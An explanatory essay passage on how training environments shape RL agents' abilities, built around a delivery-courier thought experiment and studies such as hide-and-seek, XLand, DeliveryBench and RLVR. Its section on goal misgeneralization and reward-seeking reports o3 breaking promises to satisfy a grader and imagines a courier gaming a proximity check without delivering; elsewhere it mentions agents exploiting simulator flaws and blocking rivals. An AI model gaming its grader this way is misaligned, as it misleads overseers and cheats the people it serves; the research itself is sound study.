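Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The connections that extend a plan from one square to the next encode how each move changes position, so they are part of a learned world model that the network uses to plan. When the plan reaches an obstacle, the network sends a negative signal back along it, erasing the last few steps so that another route can replace them. A courier with a similar mechanism could rule out a dead end without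 driving into it.

This finding shows a network using predictions to choose its actions, which the theorem can't establish. But planning is easier to learn in Sokoban than in a city. A step to the left has the same effect on every open square, so the network needs only a few rules, while a city has thousands of separate links to learn. The Sokoban agent also sees the whole board, whereas a courier would have to remember the city's layout and plan over streets it can't see. The agent's memory is a grid that matches the board square by square, which gives it a natural place to store a plan. The Sokoban researchers also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, and in a network of a different type. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

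## What makes an environment rich enough

Planning helps an agent solve Sokoban puzzles, and the game's simple rules make planning fairly easy to learn. Other environments might reward an ability just as much but make it much harder to learn. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo described two hypotheses about the most ambitious case, general intelligence. The *easy-paths hypothesis* is that many different environments would each lead to general intelligence in agents trained there. The *hard-paths hypothesis* is that few environments would, and designers would have to find out which features matter.

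### Useful abilities that training misses

Training changes a network in small steps, so an agent can fail to learn the most rewarding ability if a half-learned version earns less than what the agent already does.

Suppose a delivery agent makes 40 deliveries per shift with memorized routes and would make 50 with a complete map. With only a quarter of the map, it tries shortcuts that turn out to be dead ends and makes 35. Training that improves the agent in small steps would then leave it at 40, even though 50 is possible. If knowing just the blocks around the depot raised the number to 41, training could build up the map a few blocks at a time.

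Training may not produce a map of the city even if a partial map does no harm. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, noted in a summary of Ngo's argument that training probably won't produce an ability if other changes improve performance faster. If memorizing one more route always lets the agent make more deliveries than learning a few more blocks would, the agent will keep memorizing routes.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts on theoretical grounds that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Agents in a small grid world did this in sudden jumps. A courier's score might also stay level for a long time before a new ability appears, so a designer who stopped training too early could wrongly conclude that the city was too simple to produce it.

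### Board games, evolution and language models

The history of game-playing programs supports the hard-paths hypothesis. Programs mastered chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft with skills that were useless outside the game, though many people had expected this to require something like general intelligence. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) notes that even AlphaZero, which learned several board games, had to train from scratch on each one. An environment can be hard without being rich in the sense that matters here. Go is extremely difficult, but its rules and aim never change, and knowing about anything except the board doesn't help a player win.

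Human evolution shows that at least one environment can produce general intelligence, but it is weak evidence about how common such environments are. If only one planet in a billion had the right conditions, its inhabitants would see the same evidence as if every planet had them. Ngo lists features of our ancestors' lives that may have mattered, including large groups, dexterous fingers, cooked meat and long childhoods. If all of them were necessary, an equivalent environment for AI could be hard to design. Ngo also imagines giving other species as many neurons as humans have, without requiring extra energy. Most of them would probably never develop science, because solitary animals gain little from language and animals without hands gain little from complex tools.

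Language models are the best reply to this argument. GPT-3, released in 2020, acquired many human concepts by predicting text, although nobody had written that text to train an AI. This led Shah to think it more likely that designing a suitable environment won't be very hard, and to expect general AI sooner. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 made the environment seem less important. Language models have become far more capable since then, which strengthens the reply. But they learn from text, which records what millions of people have already worked out, and a delivery agent that learns only by driving has no such record.

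Other critics replied that researchers in 2020 already had plenty of games their agents couldn't play, so what the researchers mainly lacked was computing power and better algorithms. Some of the experiments below support this, because the same environment produced an ability under one training method but none under another.

### Opponents that keep improving

Other agents can make an environment richer because they change as they learn. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earn 1 point at each step if they are all out of sight, and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. Agents also lose 10 points for going too far outside the arena. For the first 40 percent of the game, the seekers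 can't move and nobody earns points.

The reward has no term for using boxes or ramps, but the agents developed six strategies in turn:

| Strategy | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and climb in | About 100 million |
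| Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Each strategy created a new problem for the other team. Seekers, for example, had little use for a ramp until the hiders began building shelters. Researchers call such a sequence an *autocurriculum*, because the agents give one another increasingly difficult tasks. The tasks are about the right difficulty, since each team plays against agents that have trained as long as it has. In self-play driving, the other road users also improve during training, but they gain nothing by defeating one another.

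Some of the strategies exploited flaws in the simulator. Seekers could ride a box only because the simulator let them push themselves along while standing on something they were holding. Competition encourages agents to find such flaws as well as more useful skills. A courier trained this way could learn tricks that would fail on real streets.

Whether the agents discovered the later strategies also depended on the scale of training. With the standard settings, they reached the fourth strategy after 34 hours and 132.3 million games, somewhat more than the rough count in the table. Halving the experience in each update made little difference to the number of games required, but with a quarter or an eighth as much, training never converged. The game and the reward were the same, so a rich environment was not enough by itself.

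Competition was also not enough without varied surroundings. When Baker and colleagues randomized the arena less, the agents developed fewer strategies, some of them simpler. For example, hiders might run away carrying boxes as shields instead of building a shelter.

The researchers also trained agents with a curiosity bonus instead of hide-and-seek. The agents moved boxes a lot when the bonus counted only new box positions, but much less when it counted everything they could observe. The bonus worked best when the designer already knew what was worth exploring. Similarly, a bonus for new streets helps a courier only because the designer has decided that streets matter.

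To find out whether the skills carried over, Baker and colleagues gave the agents further training on five new tasks. They compared them with agents trained with a curiosity bonus and agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks:

- locking a box and returning to the starting point
- finding the right order in which to lock four boxes
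- moving boxes onto marked places

They did slightly worse than the curiosity agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind each wall. When they had to build a shelter around an object, they learned a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch.

The last result is surprising, because the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse how they represented objects but not their skills, because those depended on the rest of the game. A courier's route-finding could likewise depend so much on the delivery task that it would help little with another job.

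### Variety of tasks

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many games. Their environment, XLand, generates three-dimensional worlds with ramps, platforms, movable objects and up to three players. It also generates goals by joining simple conditions, such as being near a purple cube or seeing an opponent, with "and" and "or". The agent receives its goal as an input and earns 1 point for each step on which it meets the goal, in episodes of 900 steps.

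According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. That averages about 55,000 episodes in each world but only about 300 of each game. If a world corresponds to a city and a game to a type of order, these agents saw far more types of order than cities.

Stooke and colleagues tested their agents on games and worlds kept out of training, including 42 tasks they designed by hand, such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The final agent scored in 95 percent of the generated test tasks, and the researchers found that the rest were impossible even for a person. Scoring is a low bar because it takes only one successful step out of 900. On all but the hardest tenth of the games, though, the agent earned at least 82 percent of what the researchers estimated the best mix of trained agents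 could earn.

The held-out games were still made of familiar parts. The agent had never trained on hide-and-seek, for instance, but it had trained on games in which it had to see another player. It learned to combine known goals in new ways, much as a courier who knows a city's streets might deliver to new addresses there.

The agent also developed some general habits. In one test, it had to place a purple cube near both a yellow and a black cube while keeping those two apart. It moved the cubes around for nearly a minute, checking the result occasionally, and stopped when the arrangement was right. The agent doesn't receive its reward as an input, so it had to recognize success by sight. This habit of trying and checking resembles the general search method agents learned in 1,000 mazes. Wide variety may therefore favor learning how to search over remembering locations.

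The agent's failures showed the limits of its training. In one task, it had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object, but it fell in and couldn't get out. Its training worlds had no places it couldn't escape, and the researchers suggest that it behaved as if it could not get trapped. A delivery agent trained only in a simulator where the van restarts after a crash could be similarly careless on a real mountain road.

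The agent could sometimes build one ramp, but it failed when it needed several. In another task, it had to lead a second player, which followed it around, to a particular floor. It learned to do this only after 100 million more steps of practice, or about 30 minutes. Across a selection of hand-designed tasks, such practice raised scores from 39 to 77 percent of the maximum, while agents trained from scratch for the same time reached only 9 percent. Skills from XLand therefore carried over better than skills from hide-and-seek, although the tests were different.

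DeepMind's next agent of this kind, AdA (2023), trained in a larger version of XLand. It attempted each task several times and kept its memory between attempts. On held-out tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as people do, without any change to its weights. The maze agents that Dhiman and colleagues tested never learned to do this, so their failure probably had more to do with their design and training than with variety itself. For a courier, the equivalent would be to work several shifts in each new city and keep its memory between them.

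Matthews, Beukman and colleagues have since extended this approach with Kinetix, which generates tens of millions of physical tasks in a two-dimensional world. An agent trained on these tasks solved some human-designed ones it had never seen. With further practice, it also learned some that agents trained from scratch could not. Varying the places can also help when the goal stays the same. The foraging agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* learned to explore many generated arenas in an orderly way.

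Developers of language models now train agents in a much wider variety of environments. According to Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reinforcement learning for these agents uses about a million environments. However, the agents first learn from text, so we can't infer from their success what an agent could learn from variety alone.

### Tasks of the right difficulty

With so many possible tasks, most are either too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from. The usual solution is a curriculum. Agents learn elementary skills faster in simple environments and can then use them in more complex ones, as *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) explains. An *automatic curriculum* chooses tasks based on the agent's performance, so nobody has to rank them in advance.

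XLand tests each task before using it for training. The agent being trained and one that acts at random each attempt the task ten times. With one possible group of settings, the task passes only if the trained agent beats the random one by at least 2 points every time and never scores above 450 out of 900. The first condition removes tasks that are still too hard, and the second removes those the agent has nearly mastered. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once and adjusted these settings by copying and varying those of the more successful agents.

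Removing only this filter reduced performance on the harder games by about 65 percent. Early in training, the researchers also rewarded the agent for reaching its goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again, which encouraged it to change its surroundings. A courier trained this way would deliver a parcel and then earn a reward for bringing it back. When the researchers removed both the filter and this exercise, new agents failed to learn any meaningful policy, even though XLand was just as varied as before.

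An automatic curriculum based on the agent's success might have prevented the Street View couriers' failure in South Shore, where many of the supposedly easy addresses were hard to reach by road. It would have dropped those addresses at first, because a new agent would almost never reach them, and brought them back once the agent could complete long trips.

In Kinetix, Matthews and colleagues score each task as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's chance of success. An address that the agent reaches half the time scores 0.25, while one it reaches 1 percent or 99 percent of the time scores about 0.01. Training would concentrate on addresses that the agent reaches about half the time. But an address it never reaches scores zero, so some easier delivery has to lead toward it.

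### Variety and the wrong target

An agent can learn all the skills its designer hoped for and use them to pursue something else. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. In the best-known example, from Langosco and colleagues (2022), an agent earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skillfully to the right, often without collecting the coin.

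A courier could make a similar mistake if every training delivery went to a building's main entrance. It might learn to find main entrances, and then drive past a customer waiting at the side door. The obvious solution is to vary the deliveries, sending some to side doors and courtyards, so that an agent that always went to the main entrance would lose reward.

More variety may not help if the agent's target is the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the extent to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its behavior, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A competent reward-seeker does what the grader rewards in every training task. It can therefore score as well as a model that does what its developers intended, so training does not push it to change.

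Variety may even make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose each round of training raises the odds of every strategy that worked in that round by 10 percent. A general strategy works in every task but starts out a million times less likely than a habit that works in only one. After 200 rounds on that one task, both have grown equally, so the habit is still a million times more likely. If the 200 rounds are split evenly over 20 tasks, each with its own habit, each habit grows in only ten rounds, by a total factor of about 2.6. The general strategy grows in all 200, by a factor of about 190 million, and ends up about 70 times as likely as any of the habits.

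*Physics of RL* presents a more careful mathematical model of this idea, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it is at the start. Roughly, each tenfold drop in its initial probability requires multiplying the variety by the same factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a general framework for measuring why traits spread in training. The framework predicts that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

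The same reasoning applies to abilities that designers want, such as an internal map, which helps with every order in a city. The framework therefore implies that variety favors general strategies, whether or not the designer likes them, not that variety is bad.

Højmark and colleagues found signs of reward-seeking in o3, a language model from OpenAI. They took versions of the model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each further on invented documents. The documents taught one copy that its grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise. Of the two copies from late in training, the one taught that the grader rewarded finishing tasks broke the promise 87 percent of the time, and the one taught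 that it rewarded honesty did so 9 percent of the time. For the copies from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

On average across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with its grader as training continued. Its choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during one training run. It doesn't test the prediction about variety, because the researchers compared early and late training rather than narrow and varied training.

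The effect may not occur in all models. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is one of several targets that training might favor in this way, and none is certain to arise.

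A small network that has only driven a van probably has no concept of a grader, so it is unlikely to seek reward in this sense. Reward-seeking is a more realistic concern for a courier built on a language model, which could know that software records its deliveries. The courier might notice that the software counts a delivery when the van comes within 100 meters of the address, as in the Street View task, and leave without handing over the parcel.

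### Richness in different delivery jobs

Delivery jobs differ in the kinds of variety they provide, and therefore in the abilities they are likely to produce:

| Setting | What varies | Ability it favors | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed round from one depot | Very little | Memorized routes | Any need for other streets |
| Orders between addresses all over one city | Tasks | An internal map | Learning an unfamiliar city |
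| A new city every few shifts | Places and tasks | Learning a city quickly | Time to learn any city thoroughly |
| Streets shared with other learning drivers | Other agents | Predicting what drivers will do | Any need for a map, if someone supplies the route |
| Several couriers competing for the same orders | Other agents and tasks | Predicting demand and finding faster routes | Any reason to cooperate |

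The Street View courier task belongs in the second row, although in the same research, training on more regions made it easier to move an agent to a new region. Self-play driving belongs in the fourth row.

None of the experiments described so far tested the last row. Rival couriers might push each other to improve, as the hiders and seekers did, because a shortcut stops being an advantage once everyone knows it. But a street has fewer useful objects than an arena full of boxes and ramps, so the sequence of new strategies might soon end. Some strategies could also be harmful. The hiders learned to lock away the ramps, and a courier rewarded only for its own deliveries might learn to park across the only loading bay to block its rivals.

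## Couriers that start with knowledge from text

The Street View couriers started training with no knowledge of streets, so whatever they learned about finding their way came from the training. A courier built on a language model already knows a good deal about traffic, restaurants and flat batteries before it makes any deliveries, so it could do the job well without having learned anything from the delivery goal. Its goal also takes a different form, a written instruction to earn as much as it can, and in most experiments no reward changes the network afterward.

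To find out what such a courier learns from a delivery reward, researchers have to compare the same model before and after training on that reward. Most tests only compare finished models with one another.

### A two-hour shift in a generated city

Mao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DeliveryBench*, gave seven vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, a job as a food courier in a simulated city. They generated nine cities with between 11 and 30 roads. A shift lasts two simulated hours or 300 calls to the model, whichever ends first, and the courier's goal is to maximize its net profit:

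$$P = E_{\text{base}} + E_{\text{rating}} - C$$

Here $E_{\text{base}}$ is the pay for completed orders (less for late ones), $E_{\text{rating}}$ is the total of bonuses and penalties from customer ratings, and $C$ is what the courier spends.

Each courier starts with 100 dollars, full stamina and an electric scooter whose half-charged battery lasts 1,250 meters. A courier that runs out of stamina loses 30 minutes in the hospital and pays 5 dollars. Ice cream melts next to hot food, and durian makes anything else in its compartment smell. Charging the scooter costs money and earns nothing, so a habit of charging in time would be an instrumental competence if the courier had learned it from the job.

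These are the average profits per hour, in dollars:

| Courier | Small cities | Medium cities | Large cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.3 | 31.2 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.4 | 29.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 26.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 9.8 | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 6.0 | 2.5 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.4 | 6.3 | −2.7 |
| Three human players | 63.6 | 51.5 | 55.4 |

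Much of the humans' advantage came from overlapping their deliveries. Their delivery time, added up across parallel orders and divided by the length of the shift, came to 2.90, while no model reached 1. The humans picked up one meal while another was cooking, whereas the models mostly finished one order before starting the next. The humans chose slightly worse orders than the models did, by the benchmark's measure.

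These models are now old, and Mao and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, so the profits are a poor guide to what current models could earn. The differences in style are more lasting evidence. GPT-5 often completed deliveries on a nearly empty battery, while Claude stopped to charge first. Both had the same goal and worked in the same cities, so the difference must have come from their earlier training.

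DeliveryBench tests how well a courier plans with limited time, money and energy, not whether it can learn a city's geography. The courier receives a map of the city, and its prompt lists nearby junctions and the restaurants, shops and charging stations with their coordinates and distances. A single command plans the shortest route to any point and takes the courier there. Mao and colleagues supplied this command because models were bad at finding their way in three dimensions. A courier that doesn't know how the streets connect could therefore earn as much as one that does, so it has no reason to learn them. The test is also easy in one respect, because the clock stops while the model is thinking.

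The researchers also put eight copies of the same model in one city, where they competed for orders and charging stations. Claude's hourly profit fell from 31.7 dollars when it worked alone to 14.2, and GPT-5's from 27.3 to 20.5. None of these models trained under competition, so the result shows that crowding lowered their profits, but not whether training against rivals would lead couriers to develop new skills.

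### Bidding for orders

Couriers compete more directly in *SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which uses a delivery experiment to demonstrate a city simulator. Twenty couriers, all controlled by the same model, bid against one another for orders over 5,000 steps. They could also buy scooters, buy drinks to restore their energy, and share orders. Over three runs, the average profit was 69.5 for DeepSeek-V3, 69.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43.9 for GPT-4o and 42.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini earned zero in every run, which the researchers put down to a failure to understand the goal.

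The top two models' profits varied so much between runs, with standard deviations of 17 to 21, that these results don't show which model earns more. Both also behaved erratically, sometimes spending all their money on scooters they never used. Gemini earned less, but its profits had a standard deviation of only 3.

We can learn even less about geography from this experiment than from DeliveryBench. All the runs used the same map with the graphics off, and a built-in planner carried out every journey. In a separate contest between 12 models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Qwen3-32B beat the others most often, mainly because they bid lower prices. This kind of competition gives couriers a reason to undercut their rivals but not to learn shortcuts, which the planner would find anyway.

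When Ren and colleagues made orders more plentiful, the couriers made fewer deliveries and more often chose to do nothing. The researchers suggest that the couriers were saving energy and waiting for better offers. A courier trained on profit would find out whether waiting paid, but these couriers had only their general knowledge to go by.

### What text teaches about places

A language model might have learned about a real city from its training text. But models learn the geography of countries and regions better than the details of one neighborhood, which a courier needs. The taxi-route networks described earlier show that text can convey a street map, but the best of them needed billions of tokens of journeys through Manhattan alone. Very few streets appear in ordinary text often enough for a model to learn a map of them in a similar way.

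A courier can also receive geography as text on the job, such as a customer's directions to the door. *SpatialText* (2026) tests whether models can build a mental map from descriptions of rooms. The models were good at retrieving stated facts and reasoning in a fixed frame of reference, but they failed badly when they had to take the viewpoint of someone in the scene. If told that a bakery is north of the station, such a model could probably work out that the station is south of the bakery, but it might not work out that a courier who leaves the station facing east has to turn left to reach the bakery.

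*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) converts images of scenes into detailed text with coordinates. Models did well on questions about one part of a scene and much worse on questions that required fitting all the parts together. They improved greatly when they reasoned step by step before answering, so they evidently had some spatial ability that their immediate answers did not show.

Moving through a city adds further difficulties. *UrbanGround* (2026) places agents in a full-scale model of Hong Kong, built from the territory's three-dimensional survey data. The agents see the street from their own position and can consult an interactive map, but they have to steer themselves and can't walk through obstacles. They could usually recognize what was in front of them and reason about short distances, but they were unreliable at keeping track of which way they were facing and at moving among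 pedestrians. Their trouble with direction is consistent with the trouble over viewpoints in *SpatialText*, even though that test uses only words.

Pretraining gives a courier a lot of general knowledge about cities but little of what it needs to know on a particular corner. The Street View couriers, by contrast, could get to addresses all over one part of London but knew nothing else.

### Learning on the job

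A courier built on a language model can learn from its work by keeping notes, without any change to its network. Mao and colleagues gave models four simulated hours to practice and write down what they had learned, then froze the notes and tested the models. Claude's hourly profit on one map rose from 31.7 to 44.5 dollars, and GPT-5's from 27.3 to 36.2. The weaker Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained less than a dollar an hour from one method of note-taking, and with another it earned less than without notes.

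*AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared many such methods on one-hour shifts in the same benchmark. GPT-5 mini earned 8.5 dollars an hour with a simple record of recent events and 30.7 with MemoryBank, which also stores summaries and general lessons. In one run, the courier finished a delivery with its scooter at 12 percent charge. Its notes then contained a new rule to accept an order only if the scooter's range exceeded the distance by at least 300 meters. The courier looked through the available orders, but before accepting one, it drove to a charging station 46 meters away and charged the scooter to 60 percent.

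The courier learned to keep 300 meters in reserve without being told to and without running out of battery. An agent that learns only from reward would probably have to get stranded first, perhaps many times. A pretrained courier can learn so quickly because it already knows what happens to a scooter with an empty battery and has to learn only the numbers on the job.

Copying human couriers was less successful. Mao and colleagues trained a small model on 2,110 actions by the best human player on each map, and its loss grew from 7.2 to 7.8 dollars an hour. The model imitated actions in situations where they couldn't work, such as trying to charge the scooter when it was nowhere near a station. When the researchers added written reasons and plans to the same actions, the model made a profit of 3.2 dollars an hour.

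Chen and colleagues also trained a courier by reinforcement learning, in the experiment that comes closest to the original thought experiment with a language model. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and rewarded it with the change in its earnings. Each training episode lasted at most 40 turns. One version used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a method that compares several attempts at the same task. The other, SUPO, also had the model summarize its history after every eight actions. They then tested each version in several setups, some of which added notes:

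| Setup during the test | No training | GRPO | SUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −3.07 | 5.80 | 5.48 |
| Several copies debate each decision | −3.20 | 7.87 | 6.56 |
| Alternates reasoning and acting | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| The same, with DynamicCheatsheet notes | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |
| The same, with MemoryBank notes | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| The same, with OpenClaw notes | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |

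In the plain setup, training turned a loss into a profit. Chen and colleagues say the model learned to respect the rules for each action, pick profitable orders and avoid invalid moves. None of these had a separate reward, so they are instrumental competences, and this experiment includes a measurement from before training for comparison. But the map was still in the prompt, so the model had no more reason to learn the streets than the couriers in the original benchmark had.

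It is also uncertain how much of the improvement reflected new ability. GRPO raised profit by 8.87 dollars in the plain setup. Changing the setup and adding OpenClaw notes, without any training, raised it by 6.43 dollars, about 72 percent as much. The small model could evidently do much of the job already if something organized its decisions, though the notes may also have contained lessons from experience. All these profits are low compared with the 30.7 dollars that GPT-5 mini earned with good notes. Some of the smaller differences in the table may also be due to chance.

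The model trained with GRPO did slightly worse with notes than without them. Chen and colleagues suspect that it had become used to the prompt format it saw in training. The model trained with SUPO was already used to summaries, and its profits rose when it had notes. Training can therefore make a courier worse at using information that would have helped it before.

### Rewarding only the right answer

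Developers apply simple rewards on a far larger scale to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. They call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. It became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1. To make an early version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded a pretrained language model for correct final answers and for following a required format. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of reasoning first, but the model learned to reason at much greater length, check its steps and go back when one looked wrong.

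The reward didn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so the habit of checking steps looks like an instrumental competence. But the pretraining text contains many examples of people checking their work, so the reward may have selected a habit the model already had.

The training method shows why this matters. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, then gives each answer $i$ an advantage based on its reward $r_i$:

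$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

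A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will produce at least one right answer in about 8 percent of such groups. A model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts will do so in only about one group in 1,250. The second model is much like the van that drives at random and never reaches a customer.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this limit in a controlled setting where an agent's prior knowledge sometimes conflicts with the evidence in front of it. Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged between the two. Training taught them to follow the evidence when it should override prior knowledge, but only through actions that had succeeded during training. A model learned a new action once it had seen enough groups of attempts in which that action succeeded. The researchers could calculate the required number in advance, and it held across model sizes,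 learning rates and variants of GRPO.

### Creating abilities or bringing them out

In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that this kind of training does not extend a model's reasoning beyond what the pretrained model could already do. Their evidence came from a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single problem that it solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance is

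$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 5 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 5 percent, and its pass@64, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, is about 96 percent. After training, it solves the first problem 60 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 30 percent because it is much more reliable on the first problem, but its pass@64 has fallen to 50 percent because it can no longer solve the second.

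*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this pattern for Qwen3-14B. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The report concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model but does not expand what it can do. This result is weak support for such a broad conclusion. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the whole decline may be a single problem.

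Other researchers had replied to Yue and colleagues that training can add new abilities, particularly if it continues for longer. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tested this on a trillion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. Its pass@1024 rose at first and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper interprets this as two phases: the model first extends the range of problems it can solve, then becomes more reliable within that range. But it also describes the gains of the first phase as patterns that had been dormant since pretraining, which is close to Yue and colleagues' view. It measured pass@1024 only early in training, so it can't rule out a later rise.

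A model can also gain new abilities while the total number of problems it can solve falls. If training makes five problems solvable and eight others unsolvable, the total falls by three. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems and found that some the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but as training went on, losses on other problems increasingly canceled these gains. The researchers then limited training to problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. Using only problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the pretrained model's on two difficult sets of problems. Using easier problems could lower it, and the easier the problems were, the more it fell. Since a group of eight failures gives GRPO nothing to compare, the gain probably came from problems that the model happened to solve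 on a later try.

This is the best evidence here that training can do more than sharpen existing abilities, and it casts doubt on the falling totals that the other side relies on. It is weaker evidence that the abilities were absent before. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. If it does, and training then raises its success rate to 5 percent, the problem will seem to have gone from impossible to solvable. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. A courier usually gets one chance at an order, so for its customers a success rate of one in 1,000 is hardly different from zero.

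The practical problem is getting a first success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) has a model attempt each problem many times to find the problems at the edge of what it can solve. A teacher then gives a little guidance on a few of these, enough for some attempts to succeed, and reinforcement learning continues from there. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training. The Street View couriers began training on short trips for the same purpose, since a new agent could complete them by luck.

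By late 2026, the original claim looks too strong as a general rule. Ordinary training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do sometimes, and it can narrow the model's range. It can also build on successes so rare that a test would miss them, especially if the training concentrates on hard problems or a teacher helps at the start. None of these experiments shows training working without any successes to build on.

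Part of the dispute would be easier to settle for couriers than in mathematics, because a program can generate a new city after a model has been pretrained, so the model can't have learned its street plan from text. With almost any school mathematics problem, the model may already have learned the method, and nobody can search all its training text to check. If researchers removed DeliveryBench's map and route command, trained a courier on its profits in one generated city, and then closed a bridge, a sensible detour would have to come from what the courier had learned in that city. Pretraining would still help, because the courier would have learned from it that bridges cross rivers and that a closed bridge means finding another.
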